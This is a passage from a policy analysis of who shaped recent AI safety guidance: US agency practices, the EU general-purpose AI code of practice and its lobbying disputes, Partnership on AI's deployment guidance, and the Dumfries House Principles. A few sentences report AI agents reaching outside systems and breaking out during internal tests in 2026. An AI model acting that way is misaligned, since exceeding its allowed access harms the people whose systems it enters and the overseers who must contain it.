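The agencies also don't seem to have published a draft for general comment. NIST did so for its Cyber AI Profile and received more than 1,400 comments. The agencies were probably in a hurry, since only about three months passed between the first disclosures in July and publication, and a 45-day comment period would have taken up half of that time. Because agents were still reaching outside systems, speed was a good reason to skip the comment period, but not to withhold the names of the organisations that gave feedback, which NIST could have added to its announcement in a few minutes.

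Outsiders may still be able to influence later guidance. The agencies labelled the text version 1.0 and expect new technical solutions to keep changing its details, so they could invite comments on a second version without delaying the first. According to MeriTalk, NIST also plans to form a community of interest on AI incidents and update its main guide to incident response. It is considering a separate part of that guide for misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that may cause harm. Rights and consumer groups would have much more to contribute to this work than to a text about test environments, because people who complain to them are often the first to notice that an AI system has gone wrong.

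## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to write the code of practice and put their names on the drafts, so they are easy to identify, unlike any outsiders who influenced the US key practices. The Commission published three drafts before the final text of 10 July 2025. Anyone can compare the versions to see what changed, but it is much harder to find out why, partly because companies had better access to the drafters than civil society groups did and, according to some critics, saw a late version of the text that others didn't.

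### What the code had to settle

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "providers" of general-purpose AI models, a group that includes the frontier developers. Under Article 53, providers must document their models and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model falls into this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold only a few companies have reached.

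These duties are vague because the Act doesn't list the risks providers must assess or specify how much testing is enough. Article 56 therefore provides for a code of practice with the details. The AI Office, a unit of the Commission, had to organise the drafting. If no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could impose common rules itself, as Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally* explains.

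The finished code has three chapters. The transparency chapter centers on a form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter describes the policy providers should adopt. The longest chapter, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk. Before releasing such a model, a signatory has to identify the model's risks, estimate how likely and how severe they are, and compare them with limits it set in advance. Because signatories choose their own limits, the code mainly stops them from relaxing a limit just before a release.

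### The independent chairs

The AI Office divided the work among four working groups, each with one or two chairs and two or more vice-chairs.

| Working group | Subject | Chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert |
| 2 | Assessing systemic risk | Matthias Samwald |
| 3 | Technical measures against systemic risk | Yoshua Bengio |
| 4 | Companies' internal governance of systemic risk | Marietje Schaake |

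The chairs and vice-chairs of the working groups wrote the drafts, and participants commented on them. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs say the AI Office selected them for their expertise, experience and independence, including a lack of financial interests, and for gender and geographic balance. The AI Office gave them legal advice and organisational support.

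Most of the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs were academics, and a few worked for non-profits. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the governance group, came from the Centre for the Governance of AI. People from civil society therefore drafted the code, if civil society is defined broadly enough to include academics. But they served as individuals, so neither a consumer group nor a developer could instruct or replace a chair whose draft it disliked.

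This arrangement has advantages over the others described so far. A chair with no financial interest in AI companies doesn't depend on them for access to models, unlike the US government's AI centre, and doesn't have to write down whatever a committee agrees, unlike an editor at a standards body. The main weakness is that the Commission chooses the chairs, so they may not be independent of it. The chairs also had only three weeks after comments on the first draft closed to deal with the comments and publish the second draft.

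### Three drafts and a closed final stage

On 30 July 2024, the European AI Office invited participants and opened a public consultation. Its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) was addressed to model providers, companies that build on their models, other industry organisations, civil society, rightsholders, academics and independent experts. The four subjects were already fixed, and the European Commission's *Background Consultation Trustworthy General-Purpose AI* (2024), from the same month, lists the working groups and what each would cover.

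Nearly 1,000 people attended the online kick-off meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Only eligible applicants who had signed up by 25 August could attend.

| Text | Published | Comments due | Written responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation questions | 30 July 2024 | September 2024 | 427 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 354 |
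| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | About 230 general responses, plus responses on particular subjects |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | About 160 general responses, plus responses on particular subjects |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | No further comments | None |

The fall in general responses may not mean that people lost interest, because from the second draft onwards they could also send separate forms to individual working groups. The group on risk assessment alone received about 150 for the second draft and 107 for the third. In a closing message, the AI Office counted more than 1,600 responses to the three drafts, 18 meetings, and more than 1,400 stakeholders. The message appears in *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a post by CEPIC, a trade association for picture agencies.

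The three comment periods lasted 14, 27 and 19 days, while NIST allowed 45 days for its Cyber AI Profile, which has much less legal weight. The second and longest of the three periods ran over Christmas. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) lists meetings on governance and copyright for 16 and 17 January, just after the deadline for written comments, so participants in those groups had to write their comments before they could hear the chairs discuss the draft.

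The chairs acknowledged in the second draft that, because of the hurry, they might not have got to some unchanged passages yet, and that changes based on comments might not survive. This left participants unsure whether the chairs had rejected a suggestion or not yet read it.

The last stage was the least open, because the chairs worked on the final version for more than three months after 30 March without publishing another draft. The Commission had planned to have the code ready by May, so most participants probably expected a much shorter wait.

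### Who could talk to the drafters

Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, in addition to the meetings open to all participants. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. In the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the AI Office gave two reasons for these workshops: providers were the code's main addressees, and the workshops would let them talk directly to the chairs in every drafting round. The Office promised to give all participants high-level minutes, without attributing remarks to anyone.

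The first reason is sound but incomplete. The chairs needed the developers' technical knowledge, but rights groups would also have benefited from a smaller meeting, and they waited much longer for one.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, is the most detailed account of this difference in access. The two groups interviewed participants and obtained confidential papers in which companies lobbied governments. They found that fifteen US companies were on a reported list of invitees to the provider workshops, making up nearly half of the list. About 350 other organisations, including smaller European businesses and civil society groups, could attend only the general meetings. Sources told them that participants never received the promised minutes.

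The general meetings strictly limited how people could take part. Participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted for the ones they liked, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. They had no chat function and couldn't unmute themselves. In the Commission's more favourable account of the November meetings, participants gave spoken feedback, questioned the chairs and answered polls. Both accounts could be accurate, since people could apply for speaking slots. According to the Observatory, however, the deadline sometimes passed before participants had received the document they wanted to discuss.

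Civil society groups also had trouble working together. The European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and didn't get one, so its secretary general wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies. Many non-profits had one or two people following the process, while large companies had bigger policy teams and could presumably find one another without help.

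The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) announced that the chairs planned a separate workshop for civil society in the third round. The workshop took place, but a representative of Article 19, a freedom-of-expression group, told the Observatory that officials warned participants to expect only minor changes. By then the providers were due to have their fourth round of workshops.

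The investigation also covered the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS, all of which helped the AI Office. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Intellera belonged to Accenture, and large technology companies were paying members of CEPS. In June 2025, Euronews (2025) reported that the two groups were taking a complaint about conflicts of interest to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions.

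Insiders said the consultants handled communications, prepared meetings, and reviewed or summarised written comments. The summaries could matter a good deal, because busy chairs might read only those. But the investigation found no comment that the consultants had distorted, and a public-management professor consulted for it said business ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest.

### Complaints about late access

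The most serious complaint concerns the period after the March draft, when no newer draft was public. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (30 June 2025) that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies and given them exclusive access to the latest text. If so, those companies could object to particular sentences while civil society groups were still working from the March draft.

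Nemitz was a senior Commission official until 2025, and Oueslati works for The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. They may have had good sources, but their opinion piece doesn't name the companies or describe what those companies asked for. Other reporting confirms only that the text changed late. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that some final changes made it into the last version, with mixed results on copyright. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that members of the European Parliament objected to last-minute cuts to public transparency and to weaker provisions on risk.

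Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers. This was true, but it mattered less because participants did not vote. The chairs could accept one company's argument over the objections of a hundred non-profits, or the other way round. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and Google and Microsoft argued in their lobbying papers that it went beyond the AI Act. In April, Euronews (2025) reported that the US mission to the EU had also written to the Commission to oppose the code.

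The complaint about scope deserves more attention than the one about numbers, because a code that spells out existing duties shouldn't add new ones. Companies were entitled to say where they thought the chairs had gone too far. The chairs partly agreed that the first draft needed adjusting. In the second draft, they wrote that they had sought compromises between providers and civil society and paid particular attention to proportionality. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, went further in February 2025 and promised that the code would not create "any extra burden".

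Civil society groups received a less satisfactory answer. In the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs repeated that they wanted to be as transparent and accessible as possible and asked for continued constructive criticism. Neither the Commission nor the AI Office replied to the Observatory before it published its findings. Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, left the process in protest. Other groups stayed because they feared the text would be even weaker without them, though one representative worried that taking part let the Commission claim their approval.

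### How discrimination left the list of required risks

Companies and civil society disagreed sharply about which risks every signatory would have to assess. The table traces the list of these risks from the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) to the final text.

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | Required | Required | Required |
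| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Required | Required | Required |
| Loss of control over AI | Required | Required, as "loss of human oversight" | Required |
| AI that automates AI research | Required | Part of "loss of human oversight" | Not listed separately |
| Manipulation | Required, including disinformation | Required if large-scale and harmful | Required if harmful |
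| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Required | Required, except for deliberate misuse | Not on the required list |

The third draft removed discrimination from the list of risks that companies always had to check for. The Observatory reports that under this draft, a company had to check for it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Google and Microsoft had each asked for this change after the second draft, in identical words. In an open letter, civil society groups protested against making protections of fundamental rights voluntary, and eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern". The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit that took part in three of the four working groups, warned that the third draft was moving further from the spirit of the Act.

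The Observatory blames part of this on the second draft, which it says split risks into a required category and a weaker one. But the first draft already had two categories, and said only that signatories "may" identify further risks, such as large-scale privacy violations or major accidents. The second draft strengthened the lower category, since signatories would have committed to considering a list of such risks, although it also gave companies an obvious place to put a risk they didn't want on the main list.

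The companies had a plausible legal argument. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk has to be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. A much simpler model can discriminate against job applicants, so discrimination might not qualify. But the definition expressly covers negative effects on fundamental rights, and an advanced model could spread the same bias across thousands of employers. The chairs also kept discrimination in the second draft, even though they had listed specificity to high-impact capabilities among their considerations for that draft.

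The change between December and March fits the companies' request in both timing and content, so it is reasonable to suspect that they influenced it. But the chairs also received legal advice, met national governments and read about 150 responses to their risk-assessment questions in that round, any of which may have persuaded them. In the second draft, the AI Office had already warned that parts of the risk list might belong in its own guidelines, because systemic risk had to mean the same thing for companies that didn't sign the code. Google and Microsoft's identical wording suggests that they coordinated or copied from the same source, such as a trade association, but it doesn't prove that they persuaded anyone.

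Under the final code, signatories must still look for systemic risks beyond the four required ones, including risks to fundamental rights. But while a company has to assess the danger of a cyber attack in every case, it can conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model and assess it no further. A rights group would need to see the company's reasoning to challenge that conclusion.

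### External evaluation and public reports

The change to the rule on outside testing fits less well with the theory that companies got whatever they wanted. The first draft would have had signatories ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before deploying a model, which the AI Office or suitable outside evaluators could do. The general commitment applied "as appropriate", especially to the more severe risks. The chairs asked participants when outside testing would be unnecessary or even counterproductive, and how to allow for the shortage of mature evaluation companies.

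A non-profit representative told the Observatory that the technology industry had pushed back against external evaluation, though far less than against the copyright rules. The final code still requires independent external evaluators to test the model, unless the company can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that has already met the code's requirements, or it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

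These exemptions, especially the first, may let companies skip a lot of outside testing. To show that two models are similarly safe, a company has to compare their benchmark results and features such as their architecture. It will usually have enough information to do this only for its own models and, in some cases, for models that anyone can download. OpenAI could compare a minor update with its previous release, but a developer with no earlier model would find the exemption harder to use.

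Still, the exemptions address questions that the chairs asked in November 2024, so they aren't good evidence of lobbying. The final rule is arguably firmer than the first draft because a company needs a specific reason to skip external testing. The rule is fairly favorable to independent evaluators, though companies could reasonably ask who would test the evaluators' competence.

The public reporting requirements became weaker between the first draft and the final code. Under the first draft, signatories would have published both their safety frameworks and their reports on individual models, with redactions for security and sensitive commercial information. The final code requires only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that is no riskier than comparable ones already on the EU market.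 The AI Office still receives the full framework and reports, but researchers and consumer groups may not see even a summary.

Security is a reasonable ground for keeping some details out of public reports, but the first draft already let companies remove those details, so security doesn't explain why the chairs gave up on publishing full reports. Members of Parliament complained about last-minute cuts, which makes late company influence more plausible here than in the case of external testing. Settling the question would require the versions that circulated between March and July.

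Rightsholders also lost ground on copyright. The third draft cut the number of copyright measures from eleven to six and made it optional for companies to publish a summary of their copyright policy, according to Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*. Companies would also no longer have to carry out copyright due diligence on datasets they got from others, but would have to make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information. Google and Microsoft had argued that the earlier measures would reverse the burden of proof in copyright law.

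Several of the changes the Observatory describes match what companies wanted, but it was looking for evidence of lobbying, so it concentrated on such cases. A fairer test would take a random sample of requests from companies and civil society groups and count how many of each group's requests were granted, much as Yackee and Yackee did for US regulations.

Tracing changes in the code to the people who asked for them would be difficult with what is public. The AI Office planned to publish only aggregated results from the initial consultation, without quoting respondents, according to IEU Monitoring (2024). In early 2026, a researcher requested participant lists and comments on the drafts. The Commission asked him to limit his request to 15 documents, though it later sent him several batches of attachments. The second draft briefly explains some changes, which is more than many agencies offer,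 but no comment record shows who asked for each one.

### Who signed, and what they get

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

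Meta announced in February 2025 that it wouldn't sign, five months before the final text, so its refusal is weak evidence about the final wording. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, three of the largest Chinese developers, haven't signed either. Google also cast doubt on its participation early in 2025 but later signed, perhaps because the code became milder, or because signing was the easiest way to comply with a law that applied to it anyway.

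The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for demonstrating compliance. Signatories can rely on it instead of devising their own method, and the Commission promises them less paperwork and more legal certainty. The law firm Paul, Weiss stresses in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* that the code adds no legal obligations. Signing doesn't guarantee that a company complies with the Act, and the chairs wrote in the first two drafts that following the code would not be conclusive evidence of compliance.

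ANSA (2025) reported that the AI Office would also be lenient with signatories at first, treating those that hadn't yet carried out all their commitments as acting in good faith. The Commission has indicated that it may scrutinize non-signatories more strictly.

These benefits gave companies a reason to sign, but the Commission also needed their signatures. According to Nemitz and Oueslati, some European officials had come to judge the code's success by whether the largest companies signed. They argue that this was a mistake because the Commission could have given the code general validity without any signatures. That would have been legally possible, but politically risky when the US government was already threatening tariffs over European digital rules.

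### Who had power over the code

The five questions need an extra column here, because the AI Office convened the process but the chairs wrote the drafts.

| Question | Commission and AI Office | Chairs | Developers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the scope? | Followed the AI Act and chose the four subjects | Chose the details, including the risks in each draft | Could comment in the consultation | Could comment in the consultation |
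| Who holds the pen? | Gave legal advice, with an unclear role in the last changes | Wrote all three public drafts | No | Some chairs came from non-profits, but not as their representatives |
| Who sees drafts, and when? | Presumably saw all of them | Saw all of them | Saw three, and a few US companies reportedly saw a later one | Saw three |
| Who can block, or demand reasons? | Could find the code inadequate, together with the AI Board | Could presumably resign or refuse to put their names to it | Could refuse to sign | Could leave or complain to the Ombudsman |
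| Whose names appear as authors? | Publisher | Yes | Only as signatories | No |

The chairs clearly count as co-writers under the definition used here. They controlled the drafts, and with an August deadline the Commission couldn't easily have started again without them. Civil society organisations don't count, because the chairs could reject any of their suggestions, and the drafting continued after Reporters Without Borders walked out. These organisations could still comment more often than on most official guidance, and one had a staff member among the vice-chairs.

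The largest developers fall somewhere between co-authors and consulted participants. They had no vote, and the Commission published the code without Meta, so no single company had a veto. But they discussed the text with the chairs in private, and the Commission was eager for most of them to sign. If it had ignored an objection shared by Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, it would have risked a code that almost no major developer followed. If the reports of late meetings over an unpublished text are right, these companies probably co-wrote at least the provisions they discussed there. If they only repeated their earlier comments and the chairs decided alone, they were consulted participants with unusually good access.

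The Commission's power to impose common rules should have limited this leverage, since a company that brought down the code might have faced binding rules written by officials. But the threat depended on the Commission's willingness to carry it out, and Virkkunen's promise of no extra burden must have weakened it.

### Use and revision since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a provider, evaluate a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties already applied before that date, but a company that ignored them ran little immediate risk of a Commission fine.

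There is little public evidence of how officials have used the code since then. The Commission's page on the code links to the July 2025 text and mentions neither a revision nor an enforcement case. The AI Office may ask a company for information without announcing it, so officials could have used the code without any public record.

The agent incidents that developers disclosed between July and October 2026 would be an early test of incident reporting. OpenAI and Google signed the code, and providers of models with systemic risk have to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. This duty may not have covered these incidents. Some involved models that the companies hadn't released, and a break-in during an internal test may not meet the Act's definition of a serious incident. The AI Office has to keep confidential information in such reports secret, so outsiders may never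 learn whether it received any reports.

A member of the European Parliament has challenged the code's wording in a complaint to the European Ombudswoman. The AI Act requires providers to keep information on the energy used to develop their models, but the code allegedly allows exemptions in some circumstances. The Ombudswoman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026). The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* reports that she has since asked the Commission for more clarity. She can press the Commission to explain the wording, but she can't rewrite the code.

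Much of the remaining work is interpreting the code. Companies need to know, for example, how alike two models must be before they count as similarly safe. The signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. The Taskforce is useful to companies and lets the AI Office learn about their practical problems. But its name and stated purpose suggest that it is for signatories, so a non-profit that fought to keep external testing in the code has no obvious way to attend when they discuss who is exempt from that testing.

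## Texts drafted under a non-profit convener

A non-profit can bring companies, researchers and rights groups together to write AI safety advice without a mandate from any government. It chooses the participants, runs the drafting and publishes the result, whereas the chairs of the European code worked for the Commission, which could have rejected their text. Officials may later endorse the non-profit's text or copy parts of it into their own documents.

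A non-profit can start drafting before a government has decided what it wants, and it can invite people from several countries. Companies may speak more freely to it than to an agency that might regulate them. But it doesn't have to publish drafts, answer comments or explain whom it invited. It also can't make companies follow the text, so it has reason to write something they will accept.

### The Partnership on AI's guidance

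The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a non-profit that large technology companies founded in 2016. By 2023 it had more than 100 partners from industry, universities, non-profits and the media, though the rights group Access Now had left in 2020. In 2023 PAI was preparing shared rules for developers that release large AI models, guided by a steering committee it had formed in December 2022. PAI's *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility* (2023) lists the committee's members as individuals from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network, and research centres in Canada, the United States and Britain.

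Civil society took part from an early stage, although four of the six organisations PAI named were AI developers. Others contributed through working groups, and in July 2023 PAI's board consulted experts in fields including civil rights and labour. PAI planned to publish a first version that October and invite comments from civil society, industry, the media and academics in any country.

It is unclear whether PAI needed the committee's approval for the text, so the members may have been co-writers or only advisers.

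The advice depends on what a model can do and how the developer releases it. In Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a developer first chooses one of three types of model:

- specialised models, which have narrow uses and less potential for harm, such as generating music
- advanced models, which can produce convincing text, images or audio, or work in high-consequence fields such as biology
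- frontier models, which go well beyond the current state of the art.

The developer then chooses one of four types of release: letting anyone download the model, offering it only through a service the developer controls, keeping it inside the company apart from a few outside testers, or releasing it to demonstrate a research idea. A developer that is unsure which type of model it has should choose the more capable type, and it should go through the guidance again after a major update.

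For each combination, PAI separates minimum practices from recommendations that go further. The table lists some of PAI's advice for a specialised model that anyone can download.

| Subject | Minimum | Going further |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Test for weaknesses relevant to the model's purpose | Share lessons with other companies |
| Public reporting | Publish a list of "key ingredients", such as computing power and the approach to training data | Follow an established format, such as a model card |
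| Workers who label data | Pay them above the local living wage, or use contractors that do | Survey all workers about their conditions |
| Monitoring after release | None | Review public feedback, and consider ending support for the model if necessary |
| Feedback | Give developers and users a clear way to send it | Also seek the views of people whom the system affects indirectly |

For specialised models, PAI's advice on research and security is almost the same whether or not anyone can download the model. Its advice for after release differs more. Monitoring is optional if the model can be downloaded, probably because the developer can't then withdraw the systems that other people build with it. PAI instead asks the developer to build in safety features that users can't easily remove.

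The rule on pay is precise enough for a journalist to check, but much of the rest is looser. For instance, security should match the model's "low generalized risk", and the developer judges what that requires. A union or rights group would probably have wanted both fair pay for data workers and a duty to consult people the system affects indirectly. PAI made only fair pay a minimum practice, but there is no public account of who asked for either.

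PAI calls the guidance a living document, but parts of it look dated. Its examples of chatbots include Bard, which Google renamed Gemini in February 2024. The guidance counts a model as frontier if it meets any one of its criteria, one of which is that the provider lets the model take actions in the real world. Few products met that criterion in 2023, but by 2026 a literal reading would also cover a cheap assistant that books restaurant tables.

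It is unclear whether any government or developer has since adopted the guidance. Similar advice in a later document would be weak evidence of adoption, because companies were already testing models for weaknesses and publishing model cards before PAI recommended these practices. An agency citing the guidance, or a developer publishing how it meets the minimum practices, would be better evidence. PAI still has other ways to reach officials, such as NIST's May 2026 workshop.

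The guidance might help a developer in court even if no government adopts it, because the developer could argue that it is one of the recognised frameworks that count towards a defence under the Texas AI act.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The most prominent recent text from a non-profit convener is much less detailed. On 17 September 2026, King Charles III met AI leaders at Dumfries House, a Scottish estate and the headquarters of his charity. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions on international affairs, organised the meeting. *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for* (Stan, 2026) repeated a Politico report that the King would invite about 30 people and listen without offering his own views.

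According to The Korea Times' *The king and AI* (2026), he called AI's development "deeply concerning" as well as intriguing, warned of existential dangers, and asked his guests to consider the "fundamental principles" that should guide it. The request was broad and left most of the content to others.

CNA's *King Charles warns AI leaders of 'existential dangers'* names six guests: Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sarah Friar of OpenAI, Tino Cuéllar of Anthropic, the British AI minister Kanishka Narayan, and Paolo Benanti, an adviser to the Pope. NDTV Profit's *King Charles III Urges Global AI Leaders To Establish Urgent Ethical Safeguards* (2026) reports that China was also represented and describes the guests as leading figures from industry, government and civil society. Benanti is the only named guest who might belong to civil society, and a papal adviser is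 a poor substitute for a consumer group or a union.

Ditchley developed the text in confidential talks with participants and published it on 4 December, according to *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026). *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (Thesis9, 2026) lists the ten headings. Few people would object to AI that is "safe, honest, and transparent by design", or to sharing its benefits and burdens fairly, but a critic of the industry might well have objected to the first heading, which calls AI "an essential engine of human progress".

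The text below the headings is more specific. It says that children and vulnerable adults need particular protection from manipulation, and that companies that build data centres without involving local people may face political trouble. The National, an Emirati newspaper, quotes a line saying that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". This might matter to someone harmed by a chatbot, but the companies would have plenty of room to dispute what "proportionate" means.

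Press accounts differ on one of the most important passages. Faisal (2026) reports in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* that decisions to kill or convict people, or to deny them care or freedom, must stay with a human. Thesis9, relying on Politico, describes a right to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions, in areas such as health and justice. If a hospital's software refused someone treatment, a right of appeal would let the refusal stand until the patient challenged it, while the stricter rule would require a doctor to make the decision in the first place. The document may contain both rules, in which case anyone applying it needs to know which decisions each rule covers.

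The Dumfries House Principles fall outside the definition of government guidance because a charity issued them and no public body is known to have formally endorsed them. Prime Minister Andy Burnham attended the launch at Buckingham Palace, and the King welcomed the text, but neither made it official policy. Their stated aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system, but that doesn't exclude them, since NIST's voluntary guidance doesn't prescribe one either.

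### Who wrote the principles, and what "signing" means

The Ditchley Foundation probably drafted the framework, as LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Other reports give the participants a larger role. According to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), the companies helped to develop the text and Ditchley helped to facilitate the discussions. Both accounts could be true if Ditchley's staff wrote each version and participants told them what to change. There is no public evidence on the important question of whether Ditchley could keep a sentence that a company had rejected.

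Ditchley named six companies whose people worked on the principles: Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. Constantin reports that people from government, universities and charities also took part, but doesn't name them. Antena 3's *Giganții AI s-au întâlnit cu Regele Charles și au convenit 10 reguli*, a Romanian article based on the BBC's reporting, also mentions British officials and academics only in general terms.

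Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, called the principles a welcome contribution and said engineers still had to turn them into practice, for example by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life (IT-Online, 2026). Tim Berners-Lee, inventor of the World Wide Web, and the Vatican's ambassador both attended the launch, according to LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats*. Any of the three may have helped draft the text, but praising it or attending its launch doesn't show that they did. None of these reports names a rights group, a consumer group or a union among the participants.

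LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls the companies "signatories", but Faisal reports that the principles have no list of signatories. Faisal is the weaker source because he writes for a small technology site, but his claim fits Ditchley's description of people taking part rather than companies signing. "Signing" therefore seems to mean that a company sent someone to the talks and publicly welcomed the result. At the White House, by contrast, executives signed the Accord itself. A company that breaks one of the Dumfries House Principles can more easily claim it never promised to follow them.

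Ditchley's usual rules would make the companies' commitment even weaker. Under the programme in Ditchley Foundation's *Artificial intelligence and national security in 2025* (2025), participants attend in a personal capacity and don't speak for any institution. They may use what they hear but must not reveal who said it. If these rules also applied to the talks on the principles, which is not known, an Anthropic employee who accepted a sentence did not commit Anthropic to it, and a charity could have told the public that someone had weakened a passage, but not which company had asked for the change.

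### Whether closed talks produce only general wording

The King acknowledged "robust debate" and some disagreement during the drafting. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for AI to advance more slowly, while Huang criticised that idea and wanted each company to decide when its own products were ready. The talks produced the principle that "prudence at the frontier is common sense", which both men could accept without changing what they were doing.

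Secrecy alone may not explain why Ditchley's advice was much less precise than PAI's, which was opened to public comment. PAI's committee existed for about ten months before the first version was due, while Ditchley had eleven weeks. The projects also had different aims. PAI wanted practical instructions for developers, and Ditchley wanted values and limits that companies and governments could use to judge their choices. PAI also seems to have prepared its first version before the public could comment, so at least some of its detail probably came from a fairly closed group.

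Other closed processes have also produced practical texts. CISA wrote its playbook on sharing information about AI security after private exercises with companies and officials. If Faisal's account is right, the Dumfries House talks produced at least one firm rule, on decisions to kill. If an army let a weapon choose its own targets, outsiders could point to that as a breach.

Wording probably stays general mainly because the participants disagree and nothing forces them to settle the disagreement. The chairs of the European code had to explain how companies could meet existing legal duties, and a word like "prudence" would have given a company little help in avoiding a fine. Ditchley had no such law to interpret and needed a text that the companies would welcome at a palace reception, which was more likely if the wording was vague.

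Secrecy may help people compromise, because a company can drop an objection without appearing to have lost. But it also prevents outsiders from finding out whether an earlier draft was clearer. Ditchley could publish an earlier draft without naming anyone. That would fit its usual rule, which protects speakers' identities but not what they said.

### Who had power over the two texts

| Question | Partnership on AI's guidance | Dumfries House Principles |
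|---|---|---|
| Who set the scope? | PAI, with a steering committee from companies, non-profits and research centres | The King asked for principles, and Ditchley and the participants presumably chose the subjects |
| Who holds the pen? | Probably PAI's staff, though the committee may have had a share | Probably Ditchley's staff, though some companies may have had a share |
| Who sees drafts, and when? | Presumably the committee and working groups, then anyone in a comment round planned for October 2023 | Presumably the participants, while the public saw only the final text |
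| Who can block, or demand reasons? | No known veto or right to reasons, but developers could decline to follow the guidance | No known veto or right to reasons, but companies could withhold their support |
| Whose names appear as authors? | PAI, which also named some of the organisations on its committee | Ditchley, which also named six companies that took part |

The ACLU had a better opportunity to influence PAI's text than any charity is known to have had at Ditchley. It joined a standing committee under its own name, so readers would have noticed if it had left because PAI ignored it. The departure of a charity that Ditchley never named would have attracted less attention, but the absence of Google DeepMind or OpenAI from the launch would have been embarrassing. The companies therefore had some informal power over the principles, even if Ditchley decided all the wording.

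The British government may still use the principles. The Associated Press reports that Burnham wants the G20 countries to ratify a global agreement on AI in Manchester in November 2027, at the end of Britain's G20 presidency. Ditchley's principle that humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest could go into that agreement almost unchanged. On most other subjects, negotiators would have to add who must do what and by when. PAI's guidance, though old, would give them more to copy.

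Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who leads an association for safe and ethical AI, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that the companies can't go on acting as though they alone decide what happens. British officials who joined Ditchley's talks will at least know which wording the companies accepted and which they resisted. That knowledge should help them negotiate something firmer, but rights groups outside the talks won't have it.

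## Membership, secrecy, competition law and the decision rule

A drafting group should settle its rules before it argues about the text. It should start with membership, because the number of seats each side holds largely determines the outcome under any voting rule. Few of the groups described so far have published such rules. For instance, NIST hasn't named the members of Task Group 8, and it is unclear whether PAI's committee had to approve its guidance.

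### Who is invited, and by whom

The convener usually chooses the members, so it can pick the civil society groups it expects to be agreeable. It could instead let each side fill its own seats, for example by accepting whichever representative the consumer groups elect, but someone would still have to decide which organisations count as consumer groups. An open call with published criteria is simpler, though the criteria can favour one side. For example, MeriTalk reports that NIST's AI consortium is open to organisations that can contribute expertise, products, data or models. A rights group can usually contribute only expertise.

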